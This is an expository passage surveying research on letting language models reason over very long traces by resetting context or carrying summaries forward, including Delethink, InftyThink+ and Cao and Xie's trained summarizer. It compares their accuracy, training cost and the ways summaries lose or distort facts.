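*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Delethink, which carries forward raw text instead of a summary. The model writes 8,000 tokens. The software then resets the context to the question, the first 100 tokens of the trace (which may contain a plan), and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. One segment of 8,000 tokens and four of 4,000 add up to 24,000 tokens.

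RL rewards every segment of a trace when the final answer is correct, so the model can learn to restate the information it will need before the software deletes it.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way and compared it with ordinary RL, both with a total of 24,000 tokens. Delethink was slightly more accurate on mathematics. The Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary model stopped at 24,000. After 150 more updates with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the Delethink model solved 49% of the 2024 AIME, using 36,000 tokens on average.

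Training time falls substantially only for long traces. At 24,000 tokens, an update took 215 seconds instead of 249. For traces averaging about 95,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 months for ordinary RL.

Much of the ability to continue from a fragment existed before this training. The untrained model did about as well with Delethink as with its full trace, and better at long budgets on the AIME. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the model stops less often because it has no information about the resets and its context appears to have plenty of room left.

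### Learning when and what to summarize

In both methods so far, the software determines when a segment ends. In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model can end a segment at any point by writing a summary, and the next round begins with only the question and that summary. The model first learns this format through SFT on teacher traces cut into segments of up to 6,000 tokens, with summaries written by another model. RL then rewards the whole sequence of up to five rounds, including the summaries.

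For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 29.5% to 50.9%, while ordinary RL on single traces raised it from 26.7% to 38.8%. The new method used more tokens per answer (23,400 compared with 18,300) but took less time because its contexts were shorter. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it beat ordinary RL by an average of only 1.6 points across four benchmarks.

To test whether RL had improved the summaries themselves, Yan and colleagues replaced them with another model's summaries. The replacement raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 2.9 points before RL but lowered it by 2.5 points after RL, because the model had learned to write summaries that suited its own way of continuing.

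Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they rewarded each summary by how often the attempts that followed it succeeded. A model trained only this way was no better than the untrained one, and adding this reward to their usual training made the result worse. They suspect that the signal was too noisy, because even an excellent summary gets no reward if the problem is too hard to solve in the next turn. Yan and colleagues judged a summary by the result of the complete sequence, which could come several rounds later. That might explain the difference, but the two groups also used different models and training procedures. *ReSum* (2026) also reports that RL for periodic summaries improved accuracy by 4% and shortened rollouts by 18.6%.

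Cao and Xie avoided judging summaries by final answers. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a separate model to write the summaries. They let the reasoning model write 4,096 tokens and sampled several continuations $y$. They then measured how much less likely each token became when a summary and the last 128 tokens replaced the full trace:

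$$\Delta_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid \text{question, summary, last tokens}, y_{1:i-1}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid \text{question, full trace}, y_{1:i-1}).$$

If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, $\Delta_i$ is −1.39. The reward gives more weight to tokens that the model could not predict well from the most recent text alone, because without this weighting the summary tends to copy that text. The training requires only a reasoning model that is still reliable after 4,096 tokens, not correct answers or a stronger teacher.

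### Short contexts compared with good summaries

The benefit of these methods could come from what they carry forward or from keeping the context short. Cao and Xie distinguished these explanations with a list of 64 unrelated multiplication problems, which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had to solve in order. With its full trace in the context, the model got fewer than 5% of the last problems right. It lost accuracy even though no problem depended on another and it only had to keep track of its place in the list. The context also contained its earlier mistakes, so length may not be the only cause.

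Over all 64 problems, accuracy was 46.9% with the full trace. Cutting the trace every 2,048 tokens and keeping only the last 256 raised it to 74.0%. It reached 82.2% with summaries by a trained model and 87.5% with a perfect record of which problems were done, so most of the improvement came from discarding text.

The next table compares the methods on harder tasks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning model had no special training for any of them. The mathematics column covers 220 contest problems, and the others cover logic puzzles.

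| Method | Mathematics | Zebra | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pass | 40.4% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 45.2% |
| separate summarizer, untrained | 45.0% | 51.5% | 34.0% | 34.2% |
| separate summarizer, trained | 46.5% | 54.6% | 41.6% | 46.1% |
| Reasoning Cache | 45.9% | 53.8% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Delethink | 44.6% | 52.2% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

In mathematics, every method scored 4 to 6 points higher than a single pass, and what each method carried forward made little difference. Some of the single long traces ended in loops of repeated text, but these loops nearly disappeared when Cao and Xie cut the trace every 4,096 tokens, even if they kept only a copy of the most recent text. In the puzzles, what the method carried forward mattered much more. Poor summaries lowered scores by 11 points on Futoshiki, a number puzzle in which the player fills a grid according to rules about which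 entries are larger.

These studies trained only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters in the main experiments. Aghajohari and colleagues could not afford to train larger ones, but they found that gpt-oss-120b, without further training, kept almost all of its usual accuracy on mathematics and science questions when it reasoned in segments of 16,000 tokens. These results are hard to compare with the best commercial systems because, according to Qu and colleagues, the training behind the proprietary systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is largely undisclosed.

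### Lost facts and lasting errors

A short record leaves things out. Cao and Xie used a program to extract facts from traces and check whether they appeared in the summaries. In mathematics, the untrained 4-billion-parameter summarizer kept 22% of the facts and the trained one 27%. Many of the lost facts were probably no longer needed. A more serious problem is that 30% of the facts in the untrained model's summaries were missing from the trace or contradicted it. Training reduced this share to 7%.

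Delethink can't introduce made-up facts this way, but it loses whatever the model does not repeat. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto target squares, the model often set up a coordinate system and worked out the target positions early on. The retained text frequently omitted them, and the model could hardly recover them.

Errors in a summary can also outlast the reasoning that produced them. On Futoshiki, Reasoning Cache sometimes passed on a false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution, and later attempts repeated it. In other cases, a later wrong answer replaced a correct one. With 128,000 tokens, stopping at the first complete answer would have given 49.9% accuracy, but continuing to the end gave about 41%. In mathematics, stopping at the first attempt that ended on its own gave 42.9%, but using all eight attempts gave 52.2%. Continuing after an answer therefore helps when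 the model can tell a wrong answer from a right one, the same condition that *e3* identified for guessing and checking within a single trace.

Restarting also helps little if every attempt breaks down at the same place. Cao and Xie ran Reasoning Cache on the multiplication list with attempts of up to 16,000 tokens and a perfect record of all earlier answers. Within each attempt, the context again grew too long for the model. Accuracy on the last problems was 4% after the first attempt and only 28% after the eighth. With the trained summaries, which kept every context short, it was 80%.

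Some problems require the model to keep nearly all of its earlier reasoning. Wu and colleagues expect their method to work poorly on searches through many possibilities, because the model has to remember each one it has ruled out and a summary can't list them all. Crosswords are similarly hard for Delethink because the model must keep track of every word it has filled in. Without special training, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as well with Delethink as with their full reasoning traces on 7-by-7 grids, but did worse with Delethink on 14-by-14 grids.
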